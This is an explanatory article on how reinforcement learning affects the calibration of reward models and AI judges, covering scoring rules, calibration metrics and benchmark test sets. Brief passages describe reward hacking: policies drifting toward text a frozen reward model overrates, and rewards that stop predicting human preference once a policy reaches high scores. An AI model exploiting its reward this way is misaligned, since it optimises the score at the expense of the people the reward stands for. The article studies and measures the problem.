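# How reinforcement learning changes the calibration of reward models and AI judges

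## What a judge's probability means, and where reinforcement learning enters

Reward models and AI judges score the answers of language models. Developers use the scores to train a language model, to pick the best of several answers, and to compare systems. Many of these scores amount to probabilities, such as an 80% chance that people would prefer one answer to another, or that an answer's result is correct. A judge is calibrated if the outcomes it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try out answers and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. It can improve a judge's calibration or damage it, depending largely on where in the process the training happens.

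Calibration matters in practice because large developers now train models on judges' scores. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 among the models trained with language-model judges. DeepSeek-V4 even serves as its own judge during training. None of the developers' reports gives the calibration of the judge's scores.

### A policy, a reward model and an AI judge

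The policy is the language model whose answers receive the scores. The word comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. Here the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole answer.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. Answer A is "Canberra." Answer B is a warm paragraph about Sydney's harbour and opera house that names Sydney as the capital.

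A reward model reads a prompt and one answer, then returns a single number without giving reasons. For example, it might return 2 for answer A and 1 for answer B. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual design as a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one score. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one.

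An AI judge is a language model that works from written instructions. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, an evaluation of chat models. The prompt instructs the judge to compare two answers, explain the comparison briefly, and then give a verdict of A, B or C, where C is a tie. The judge must also avoid favouring the longer answer or the one that comes first. Given the Australian pair, such a judge might write two sentences about Canberra and finish with "A". Other judges grade each answer, or place the pair on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

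### From scores to probabilities

A reward model's scores become probabilities through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. The scores 2 and 1 from the Australian example therefore mean a 73% chance that a rater picks "Canberra". Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because a constant added to every score cancels out of the formula, so a score of 102 on its own is not a measure of quality.

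The training data make this worse because each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, so fitting the model doesn't determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore treat Bradley–Terry scores as meaningful only within one prompt. An answer that scores 5 on a poetry prompt may well be worse than one that scores 3 on a coding prompt.

Multiplying the scores does change the probability. Doubling scores of 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises it from 73% to 88%. The reward model still ranks every pair as it did before, so its accuracy is unchanged, but all its probabilities have moved away from 50%. If they were well calibrated before, they are now overconfident, so a reward model can be very accurate and still poorly calibrated.

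### Three ways to read a probability from a judge

An AI judge that ends with "A" has given a verdict and no probability. There are three common ways to get one.

The token probability comes from inside the model. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every candidate. If "A" has 0.90 and "B" has 0.06 at the point of the verdict, rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives 94% for A. This takes only one run, but the user needs access to these probabilities. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) notes that many commercial models do not provide them, and that when the judge must answer in a rigid data format, the probabilities cluster above 0.999, where they hardly distinguish one verdict from another. With three judges from the Qwen3.5 family, a randomly chosen right verdict had a higher token probability than a randomly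 chosen wrong one only 32% to 49% of the time, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

Stated confidence is a number that the judge writes when prompted for it. This method works with any model and takes almost no extra computation. The judge generates the number as text, like the rest of its verdict, so the number doesn't have to match the token probabilities.

To calculate a vote share, the user runs the judge several times with random sampling and counts the verdicts. If eight of ten runs end in "A", the confidence in A is 80%. The vote share measures how consistently the judge reaches a verdict, so a judge that makes the same error in every run will show 100% confidence in the wrong verdict. Ten runs also take ten times as much compute as one.

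Some methods combine stated confidence with token probabilities or repeated sampling. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averages over the ten digits that could follow "0." in a stated confidence, weighting each by its token probability. It also averages the stated confidence of all runs that agree with the majority answer.

These readouts give different results on the same judge. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared them on two small open models with no extra training as judges. The table shows the expected calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between confidence and observed frequency. Lower is better.

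| Readout | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 0.118 | 0.185 |
| Stated confidence after written reasoning | 0.087 | 0.169 |
| Vote share, 10 runs | 0.140 | 0.217 |
| Vote share, 30 runs | 0.137 | 0.208 |
| Token probability | 0.129 | 0.210 |

Stated confidence after reasoning does best on both models here, but the ratings in this test came from a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas. On pairs judged by real people, stated confidence can do worse than vote share. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports an error of 0.065 for the vote share of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 0.194 for its stated confidence. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge on the same data, the vote share had the larger error, 0.223 against 0.121. I would not trust a claim that a judge is overconfident without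 knowing which readout was used.

### Calibration, and the event it refers to

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains calibration with the example of a classifier that is 80% confident on a set of inputs. If the classifier is calibrated, it is right on 80% of them, and the same holds at every other confidence level. A judge is overconfident if its probabilities are more extreme than the observed frequencies, for example if only 70 of 100 verdicts with 90% confidence are right. It is underconfident if its probabilities are less extreme, for example if 85 of 100 verdicts with 60% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of groups of verdicts, and a judge that is calibrated on one collection of prompts and answers may not be calibrated on another.

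A judge's probability must also refer to a specific event, which can be either a rater's preference or an answer's correctness. Li and colleagues use preference, and define their target as the chance that a randomly chosen rater from some population prefers answer B to answer A. If 80 of 100 raters would pick B, the right probability is 80%, and a judge that reports 100% is wrong even though most raters prefer B. Correctness means that the answer matches a known solution or passes a test.

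For some prompts, answers can only be judged by preference. Lambert compares two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, and no reference answer could settle which is better. Answers to factual prompts can also be judged for correctness, and the preferred answer may not be correct. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in preference data is often only the better of the two offered, and both may be false.

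*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a test case that shows how much a forecast of accuracy can differ from a forecast of what raters would choose. A user asks how the US presidential election works. One answer admits ignorance and suggests a web search, while the other is fluent and detailed but gets the number of electors wrong. The preference models (Anthropic's name for its reward models) strongly favoured the fluent answer. This was a confident mistake as a forecast of accuracy, though it may have been about right as a forecast of what raters would choose; we can't tell from the example alone. Bai and colleagues suspect the models also favoured that answer because people wrote both answers, while the models had trained only on text from language models.

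### Disagreement and ignorance

A probability near 50% can mean that raters disagree (aleatoric uncertainty). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too verbose. A probability near 50% can also mean that the judge has had too little relevant training data to tell which answer people prefer (epistemic uncertainty).

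*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, splits the total variance of a preference into these two parts. Suppose ten reward models trained on the same task each estimate the probability that raters prefer answer A. If all ten give 50%, the variance is 0.25 and all of it comes from disagreement among raters. If five give 95% and five give 5%, the average is still 50% and the total variance is still 0.25, but about 0.20 of it comes from the spread between the models, which is ignorance, and only about 0.05 from disagreement among raters. Training on more comparisons should reduce the spread between the models but would not make the raters agree.

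Whether a judge's uncertainty reflects missing knowledge or disagreement among raters depends on what it is predicting. The capital of Australia is a settled fact, so a judge that gives Canberra a 60% chance of being correct lacks knowledge. If it gives one of the goldfish poems 60%, that may be exactly the share of raters who prefer that poem.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer one score and treats all disagreement with those scores as chance. A statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), states the underlying assumption that all annotators share one preference mechanism. The model therefore can't distinguish two groups with fixed, opposite preferences from one group that chooses at random. A developer needs more than a single score to separate disagreement among annotators from the model's ignorance. *Uncertainty-Aware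 Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for example, measures ignorance by the spread between several trained estimators and disagreement by the spread between several human ratings of the same item.

### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning for a language model repeats four steps. The training program draws a prompt. The policy writes one or more answers, with some randomness so that they differ. A reward model, an AI judge or an automatic check gives each answer a numerical reward. An optimizer then adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers whose reward was higher than expected more probable and the others less probable. In the next round, the adjusted policy writes new answers.

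The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard choice in early work on chat models, trains an additional model to predict the reward, and it limits how much one update can change the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the additional model and instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt, comparing each with the rest.

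A policy that chased reward alone would drift towards whatever text the reward model overrates. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty, and the policy maximizes

average reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before this training. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Bai and colleagues used a very weak penalty, with β set to 0.001, and thought it might be unnecessary. Lambert reports that many recipes for training reasoning models leave the penalty out.

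The reward comes from one of two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect preferences, fit a reward model to them, and then run the loop with the model's scores. With a right-or-wrong reward, a program compares the final answer with a known solution and returns 1 or 0. A related method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), adjusts the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model or the loop. DPO is not strictly reinforcement learning, but it serves the same purpose and appears in the same calibration studies.

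### Three places where it touches a judge

Does reinforcement learning make judges overconfident? The answer can differ between three situations.

**Most AI judges are built on chat models that have already been through RLHF.** They inherit whatever that training did to the model's confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models of up to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers per question and measured the model's confidence in an answer by the share of samples that gave it. Pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered without written reasoning. Models with chat training were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, calibration stayed fairly good after training on example answers and became much worse after DPO. These experiments tested question answering, which is a different task from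 judging. Written reasoning also made the pretrained models underconfident on mathematics, so not every distortion comes from preference training.

**The judge itself goes through reinforcement learning.** The developer chooses the reward, which may or may not favour accurate probabilities. Li and colleagues used GRPO with a reward based on the Brier score, which penalizes the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome. Their Qwen judge had a calibration error of 0.102, compared with 0.169 for the untrained model's stated confidence after reasoning. Their Gemma judge's calibration error did not improve (0.088, compared with 0.087), though its probabilities moved closer to the actual split among raters. Radharapu and colleagues found that J1, a family of trained judges, had broadly similar calibration to the same models used with only a prompt. *Position* (2026) warns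 that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, but that general warning is not enough to predict how a particular reward will affect a particular judge.

**The policy changes while the judge stays frozen.** The judge's calibration can still shift because it is scoring different answers. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained one preference model on each half, and then trained policies using one of the models as the reward. Both models gave the policies similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, which the researchers interpreted as overconfidence in the policies' performance. The same kind of preference model had been well calibrated, or slightly underconfident, on ordinary held-out comparisons.

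This drift does not always happen. Agnihotri and Kapoor logged 25,600 answers from a small policy as it trained on mathematics problems, with a frozen judge that estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The judge's calibration error on those answers was 0.074, and the gap between reward and truth stayed stable. Using the same underlying model's token probabilities as the estimate gave an error of 0.141. When they restricted training to problems that the policy mostly failed at the start, the judge became overconfident, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 when 17% were correct.

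## How to measure whether a judge is calibrated

A developer measures a judge's calibration by comparing its probabilities with known outcomes. The arithmetic is simple, and mistakes usually come from the choice of labels, the way the developer obtains the probability, or a score that improves for reasons other than calibration.

### The target, the labels and the answer order

The developer first decides whether the judge's probability refers to a rater's preference or an answer's correctness, then collects labels of that kind. Raters' preferences are a poor substitute for correctness labels on hard problems. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) argues that raters who cannot check a proof or a program may favour the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. A judge that predicted those preferences perfectly would look miscalibrated when tested against an answer key.

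The labelled cases also have to resemble the ones the judge will score in use. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested eight small open judges on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and summarization. The mean squared error of the judges' raw probabilities ranged from 0.125 to 0.875. Some of that spread is noise, because each test had only 24 answers, but a good result on one task is still weak evidence about another. The reliability of a judge's probabilities can also vary between criteria. Qi and colleagues found that a GPT-4.1-mini judge's token probabilities separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones almost perfectly when it checked grammar, but only a little better than chance when it checked for overpromising.

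When a judge compares two answers, the developer should run it twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, because many judges favour one position. Agnihotri and Kapoor average the probabilities from the different orders. If a judge gives 0.90 to whichever answer comes first, answer A gets 0.90 in one run and 0.10 in the other. The average is 0.50, which correctly shows that the judge has no preference between the answers themselves. A reward model scores each answer separately, so it doesn't need the second run.

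Tan and colleagues also run each judge twice, but they use its verdicts and count a pair as wrong if the verdict flips. Under this rule, a judge that guesses at random scores 25%, since it has to be right twice. A score a little below 50% on JudgeBench is therefore not necessarily worse than guessing. For calibration, confidence from one run should be compared with single-run accuracy. Comparing it with the stricter two-run accuracy makes the judge look more overconfident than it is.

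### Reading the probability and drawing the diagram

The developer then chooses one measure of confidence (token probability, stated confidence or vote share), uses it throughout, and decides in advance how to score unusable outputs. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence on four-option questions and scored each refusal or unreadable reply as a random answer with 25% confidence. Excluding these replies would have made models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they should. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time.

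A reliability diagram shows how closely a judge's probabilities match its accuracy. The developer sorts the verdicts into bins by probability, such as 0.9 to 1.0, and plots the share of correct verdicts in each bin against the bin's average probability. If the judge is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and for probabilities above 0.5, points above it mean underconfidence. The diagram should also show how many verdicts each bin holds. Almost all the verdicts would fall at one point if the token probabilities clustered above 0.999, like those Qi and colleagues found.

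Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, 800 with a confidence of 0.95 and 200 with a confidence of 0.60. It is right on 640 of the 800 (80%) and 130 of the 200 (65%). On a reliability diagram, the first group is well below the diagonal and the second is slightly above it. Overall, the judge is 77% accurate with an average confidence of 0.88.

### Five scores and one example

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

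ECE = sum over bins of (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy − average probability|

In the example, ECE is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.13. ECE is easy to interpret, but it does not measure whether the probabilities are informative. If the judge gave 0.77, its overall accuracy, for every verdict, its ECE would be 0, but its probabilities would not help anyone tell a safe verdict from a doubtful one. For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but never use it to choose between methods.

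The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = average of (p − y)²

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when the judge reports the true probability. For a verdict with an 80% chance of being right, reporting 0.80 gives an expected score of 0.160, and reporting 0.95 gives 0.1825. The example judge scores 0.192. The Brier score combines accuracy, calibration and informativeness in one number, so you can't tell from a better score which of them improved.

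Log loss is also a proper scoring rule:

Log loss = average of −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Log loss penalizes wrong verdicts far more heavily when the judge is confident. The loss is 3.0 for a wrong verdict given with probability 0.95, 6.9 at 0.999, and infinite at 1. Afrin and Shihab therefore keep probabilities at least one millionth away from 0 and 1, which limits the loss for any verdict to 13.8. A few extreme errors can still dominate the average, and the result then depends on the limit chosen.

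The Kuiper statistic needs no bins. The developer sorts the verdicts from the lowest probability to the highest and keeps a running total of y − p, divided by the number of verdicts. The statistic is the highest value of this total minus the lowest, counting the starting value of 0. It equals the largest gap, over any unbroken range of probabilities, between the number of right verdicts and the number the probabilities predict, as a share of all verdicts. In the example, the total rises to 0.01 after the 200 less confident verdicts and falls to −0.11 after the rest, so the statistic is 0.12. Overconfidence and underconfidence at neighbouring probabilities can cancel out, and a judge that always gives 0.77 again scores 0. Radharapu and colleagues weight each verdict by its confidence, which would lower the statistic in the example to 0.114.

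AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the chance that the judge gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct verdict than to a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation. Afrin and Shihab note that AUROC stays the same under any strictly increasing change to the probabilities. A judge could squeeze all its probabilities into the range from 0.98 to 0.99, in the same order, and keep the same AUROC.

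The table compares the example judge with one that always gives 0.77 and with a corrected version that gives 0.80 instead of 0.95 and 0.65 instead of 0.60.

| Probabilities | ECE | Kuiper | Brier | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.192 | 0.643 | 0.568 |
| 0.77 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0.177 | 0.539 | 0.500 |
| 0.80 and 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.1735 | 0.530 | 0.568 |

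The constant beats the original judge on four of the five scores. The original probabilities contain some information about which verdicts are more likely to be correct, but their overconfidence hurts those four scores more than the information helps. Correcting the overconfidence improves the Brier score by 0.0185, while telling the two groups apart improves it by only 0.0036 over the constant.

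### How a good score can mislead

A judge that always reports 100% confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate. If training raises its accuracy from 60% to 75%, its ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.25, even though its confidence is no more informative than before. GPT-4o came close to this case in an audit of 14 judges (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*), with an error rate of 50.3% and a vote-share ECE of 0.471. The Brier score of an always-certain judge also equals its error rate, so switching to a proper scoring rule does not solve the problem by itself.

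A useful check is to compare the judge's Brier score with accuracy × (1 − accuracy), the score it would get if it always reported its own accuracy as its confidence. The example judge scores 0.192, which is worse than the 0.177 it would get with that constant confidence. AUROC is also useful because it is 0.5 for any judge with constant confidence, however accurate the judge is.

Overconfident judges look better calibrated on easy test sets. A judge that always states 95% confidence looks calibrated on pairs where it is right 95% of the time, but has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.20 on pairs where it is right 75% of the time. Radharapu and colleagues measured judges' stated confidence on RewardBench, an older and mostly easy test set, and on the harder JudgeBench. An 8-billion-parameter Llama judge had an ECE of 0.038 on RewardBench and 0.188 on JudgeBench. Its J1 counterpart looked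 almost perfectly calibrated on RewardBench, with an ECE of 0.007, but had an ECE of 0.263 on JudgeBench.

The choice of bins also changes ECE. With a single bin from 0.5 to 1, the example judge's ECE falls from 0.13 to 0.11, because the small underconfidence now offsets part of the overconfidence. Narrow bins inflate ECE, because each holds few verdicts and chance gaps between confidence and accuracy count as error. A perfectly calibrated judge with 350 verdicts spread evenly over five bins between 0.5 and 1 would still have a measured ECE of about 0.04 on average. A difference of 0.02 between two judges on a set of that size is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

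The choice of calibration score can also change how much better one readout looks than another. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge on JudgeBench, Radharapu and colleagues report nearly equal ECEs of 0.171 for vote share and 0.188 for stated confidence. Their weighted Kuiper statistic clearly favors vote share, at 0.076 against 0.205 for stated confidence. The weighting makes low-confidence verdicts count for less, which may explain part of the difference.

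Good calibration on average can hide opposite errors in different groups. Suppose a judge gives 0.75 to every verdict and is right 90% of the time when the better answer is also the longer one, but only 60% of the time when it is the shorter one. With equal numbers of each, its ECE is 0. Multicalibration is the stricter requirement that a judge's probabilities match how often it is right within every group on a chosen list. It is hard to test because sampling noise can look like calibration error. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the multicalibration error of probabilities known to be exactly right, and the estimate was above zero at every sample size tried.

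Finally, a single label per pair hides disagreement among raters. Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer A in each of 100 pairs, and 50% do in each of another 100. A judge that gives A a probability of 0.70 in all 200 pairs is calibrated, since A wins about 140 of 200 votes, but its probability is wrong for every pair. Its Brier score would be about 0.21, while the exact probabilities would score about 0.17. A developer with one vote per pair can calculate the 0.21 but has no way to know that 0.17 was the best possible score.

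Collecting more votes per pair improves the estimate of how many raters prefer an answer, but only gradually. If 60% of raters prefer an answer, a random sample of five will have exactly three who choose it only 35% of the time. Dai and colleagues found that with few labels per case, a model can fit the observed vote shares well and still be far from the true probabilities.

### What the common test sets contain

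Four public test sets supply many of the labels in this field. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has separate parts for preference and correctness. JudgeBench covers correctness only. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced RewardBench with harder material, mostly from new human prompts. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs built to test whether style skews a reward model's assessment of content.

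| Test set | Contents | Target |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, preference | 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 models, with one user vote per pair | Preference |
| PPE, correctness | 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, from five benchmarks with automatic checks | Correctness |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs from GPT-4o and 270 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with one right and one wrong answer | Correctness |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts in six domains, mostly with one acceptable answer among four | Correctness, following instructions, safety |
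| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, each with a good and a bad answer in three styles | Correctness, safety |

Only the preference part of PPE can show whether a judge predicts what people choose. Its votes come from 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. Frick and colleagues leave out ties when they calculate accuracy, so a calibration test on the same pairs gives little information about close calls. PPE's Brier score evaluates the ranking of the 20 models, not the judge's probability for each pair.

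A judge's accuracy on JudgeBench can depend on which model wrote the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 64.3% of the pairs written by GPT-4o and 44.8% of the pairs it wrote itself. If its confidence stayed the same, it would be far more overconfident on its own answers. This is a particular concern for developers who use one model as both policy and judge.

RewardBench 2 has four answers per prompt, so a judge that can only guess should give each answer a 25% chance of being correct. In its factuality domain, two language models had to agree on each label, and the researchers spot-checked the labels. If 5% of such labels were wrong, a judge that was always right and 100% confident would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05. The Ties subset, which has several right answers per question, tests whether a reward model's scores differ more between right and wrong answers than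 among the right answers.

In one RM-Bench example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct description of Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to a copy with one crucial word wrong, and 4.66 to a longer wrong version. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores give the correct answer a 50% chance of being preferred to the short wrong one and a 46% chance of being preferred to the long one. The model missed the error, but its probabilities were close to 50%, which indicates low confidence.

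All four sets were still in use in 2026. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested their judge on all of them, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used RewardBench 2 without the Ties subset. JudgeBench has become easier for strong models. Tan and colleagues measured an accuracy of 56.6% for GPT-4o and 80.9% for o3-mini, and Tian and colleagues later measured 85.4% for DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a majority vote over ten runs. As accuracy rises, JudgeBench may make overconfident judges look better calibrated than they are, as RewardBench does now.

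### Recent tests of stated probabilities

ConfidenceBench applies the Brier score to stated confidence. It has 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known texts, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models each answered every question three times. The models rated only their own answers, so the results are indirect evidence about judges.

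The table shows six of the models. The last column is the Brier score of a constant set to the model's own accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Constant's Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
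| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated model because of its Brier score. GPT-5 Standard has a slightly lower ECE, however, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has the same Brier score to three decimals. Gemini reaches that score with more right answers, while the confidence of Claude Opus 4.6 does more to separate right answers from wrong ones.

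Another baseline is a random guesser that always reports 25%, which scores 0.1875. Five models do worse. This baseline is a little unfair, because a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% is perfectly calibrated but scores worse, at 0.25. Claude Opus 4.1 does better than the constant in the last column, Gemini 2.5 Pro does about the same, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does much worse.

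ProbabilityBench generates its own cases so that the true probabilities are known. In one scenario, an AI worker writes a random 16-letter identifier and, half of the time, replaces the letter at a certain position with a secret one. The model under test is told only that the secret letter is one of eight. If the identifier has one of those eight letters at that position, the exact chance that the worker planted it is 26/34, or about 76%, because an unaltered identifier would match 8 times in 26. Two other scenarios concern peer review and company defaults.

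Since the true probability is known, Dai and colleagues can subtract the unavoidable part of the log loss and report only the excess, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Reporting 95% when the true chance is 76% gives an excess of about 0.2. They compared 16 models, each with 25 solved examples in its prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra had the smallest average excess on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the smallest on the other two scenarios.

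More examples did not always help. On peer review, the excess for Jev, a model built to output probabilities, fell from 0.248 with no examples to 0.203 with 50. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it rose from 0.199 to 0.411. A developer who adds examples to a judge's prompt should therefore measure its calibration again, even if the judge has not changed.

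## Reward models trained on preference pairs

Preference training can leave a scalar reward model well calibrated, overconfident or underconfident. The standard loss is lowest on average when the model's probabilities are accurate, and a model that makes one pass over its training pairs can be well calibrated on new pairs of the same kind. Reward models tend to be overconfident when they fit individual labels too closely or score answers unlike those they trained on. Noisy labels move their probabilities closer to 50%, which can reduce overconfidence or cause underconfidence.

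### Why the loss favours accurate probabilities

For each training pair, the reward model scores the answer that the rater chose and the one that the rater rejected. The Bradley–Terry loss is

loss = −ln σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

where σ is the logistic function. This is the log loss on the rater's choice.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and many raters label the pair. If d is A's score minus B's, the average loss is

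−0.7 ln σ(d) − 0.3 ln(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this expression with respect to d is σ(d) − 0.7. It is negative when the model gives A a probability below 70%, so training widens the gap, and positive above 70%, so training narrows it. The loss is lowest at exactly 70%, where the gap is 0.85.

| Probability given to A | Score gap | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.632 |
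| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.611 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.639 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.389 |

Extreme confidence is expensive here. A model that gives A 99% has twice the loss of one that gives both answers an even chance.

The derivation assumes that the model can set the gap for each pair independently, but it can't, because it gives each answer only one score. If 70% of raters prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the two gaps add up to 1.69, so the model has to predict that 84% prefer A to C. If only 60% actually prefer A to C, no set of scores is right for all three pairs, and training makes the model overconfident about some pairs and underconfident about others.

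Training on preference pairs calibrates a reward model only to preferences. A developer who needs the probability that an answer is correct, for instance to block unsafe answers, has to add a separate calibration step, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

### What happens with one label per pair

Preference datasets often have only one label per pair. The loss for that pair is then −ln σ(d), where d is the reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.313 at a gap of 1 to 0.049 at 3 and 0.00005 at 10, and never reaches a minimum. A model with enough capacity to memorize the pair will therefore move towards predicting with 100% probability that the rater's choice is the preferred answer.

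*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates the problem with three answers whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the gap between the first two answers. The first answer has a 73% chance of winning the single comparison with the third, and if it wins, the fitted model scores it infinitely far above the third. The other 27% of the time, the model scores the third answer infinitely far above the first, and a policy trained on these scores would learn to give the worse answer.

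More data of the same kind does not always help. If the distribution of comparisons is fixed, the fitted scores converge to the true ones as the data grow. But Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that for any dataset size above 500 comparisons, there is a three-answer problem with at least a 9% chance of an arbitrarily large excess loss on new data. The difficulty comes from pairs that raters rarely compare, and a large dataset can still have many such pairs.

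Real reward models are partly protected from memorizing individual labels because they do not store a separate score for each answer. If raters choose the more concise answer in 70 of 100 similar pairs, those pairs work somewhat like 100 labels on one pair, as long as the model doesn't learn to tell the pairs apart. Repeated passes over the data make memorization easier. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao cite earlier RLHF work in which a reward model's loss on test data could rise after a single pass over the training set.

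Keeping only the majority verdict of several raters causes a different distortion. If 70% of raters prefer A, the majority of three raters will pick A 78% of the time, and the majority of nine will pick it 90% of the time. A reward model trained on majority verdicts can be perfectly calibrated to those verdicts and still be overconfident about what an individual user will prefer. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), for example, fits Bradley–Terry models to such aggregated labels from two datasets.

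### An early measurement, and its limits

Bai and colleagues tested the calibration of their preference models on a held-out 35% of their dataset, which had about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. They grouped the held-out pairs by score gap and compared the accuracy in each group with the probability the Bradley–Terry formula gives for that gap. Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Models trained on both kinds of data were slightly underconfident, meaning they were right a little more often than the formula predicted.

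The two kinds of data conflict, since a model trained on one performs much worse than chance on the other. A single pass over this harder mixture may leave the score gaps too small, which could explain the underconfidence, but the measurement does not test this.

The training setup probably helped calibration. Bai and colleagues typically trained for one epoch, and the held-out pairs came from the same raters and language models as the training pairs. They also discarded every comparison in which the rater chose the weakest available level of preference. The results therefore provide little evidence about pairs that raters found nearly equal, and a model calibrated on the remaining pairs may be overconfident when users see little difference between two answers. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters on only about 63% of a sample, so a model calibrated to these raters' preferences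 is not calibrated to everyone's.

Bai and colleagues concluded that, if a reward model's scores are calibrated, a rise in reward during reinforcement learning should predict how much more often people will prefer the policy's answers. A gain of one point corresponds to about 174 Elo points (Elo is a rating system for paired contests), or a 73% win rate against the earlier policy. They limited this claim to users who resemble their raters and to scores within the range they had tested. When the policy reached much higher scores, they found that the reward no longer reliably predicted people's preferences.

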